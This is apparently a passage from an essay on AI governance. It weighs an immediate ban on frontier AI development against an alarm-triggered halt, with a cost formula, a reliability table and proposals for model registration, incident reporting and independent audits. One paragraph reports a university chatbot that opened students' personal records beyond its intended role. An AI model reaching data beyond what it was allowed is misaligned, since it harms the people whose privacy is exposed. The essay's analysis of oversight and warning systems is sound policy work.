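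Keep the earlier scale, and let a halt cost 4 points, the difference between winning and a mutual halt. An immediate ban then costs 4 for certain. Under an alarm, let D be the chance that development is heading for catastrophe, a the chance that the alarm then stops it in time, and f the chance of a false alarm if there is no danger. The expected cost is

D × [100(1 − a) + 4a] + (1 − D) × 4f.

With a false alarm rate of 10 percent, the alarm costs less than the ban only if it is at least this reliable:

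| Chance that development is heading for catastrophe | Share of real dangers the alarm must stop in time |
|---|---|
| 5% | 29% |
| 10% | 66% |
| 20% | 85% |
| 50% | 96% |

Someone who puts the danger at 5 percent can accept a mediocre alarm, but someone who puts it at 20 percent needs one better than any now in use. The test in the earlier example caught 80 percent of threshold crossings. If governments managed a timely halt after 80 percent of the detected crossings, the alarm would work for 64 percent of all crossings, which is slightly too few even for someone who puts the danger at 10 percent.

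Late alarms matter far more than false ones in this calculation. At a danger of 10 percent, tripling the false alarm rate to 30 percent raises the required reliability only from 66 to 74 percent. But the formula leaves out that a false alarm makes people less likely to believe the next one. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz calls the 2023 pause letter a mistake and an example of overreach in a good cause. Six months passed without a disaster, and critics could cite that against later warnings. A ban that starts long before most people see any danger runs the same risk, because voters may tire of it before the danger arrives.

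There are signs that a real alarm would come late. According to *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in one of its models, and the Financial Times reported soon afterwards that the company had dismantled the team that judges whether a model has crossed such thresholds. August, an AI auditor, adds that OpenAI staff had seen warning signs for weeks before outsiders learned of the Hugging Face attack.

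Smaller warnings often go unrecorded. In one audit, August found that a university's chatbot, meant for general questions about dates and organisation, had been opening students' personal records. The engineers fixed it but made no official record, because no rule required one. August would require developers to register frontier models before deployment, report incidents by a legal deadline and admit independent auditors to their test environments. These rules would make any alarm more reliable. They would not require anyone to slow down, so governments could adopt them while still disagreeing about a ban.

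The response could also be faster. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could order American companies to slow down today with almost no preparation, starting with a temporary pause on improving frontier capabilities, including those of internal models. Preparation would make the order less burdensome and more effective. Other governments would also have to act, but a credible American halt would remove one of the main reasons for rivals to continue.

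The table also makes a ban look better than it would be, because it assumes that the ban takes effect at once and that everyone obeys it. If a ban worked only 80 percent of the time, the loss would be 4 points plus a fifth of the danger. At D = 10 percent, an alarm would then need to stop only about 46 percent of real dangers to do as well as the ban. Governments that favour a ban will also need an alarm while they negotiate it.
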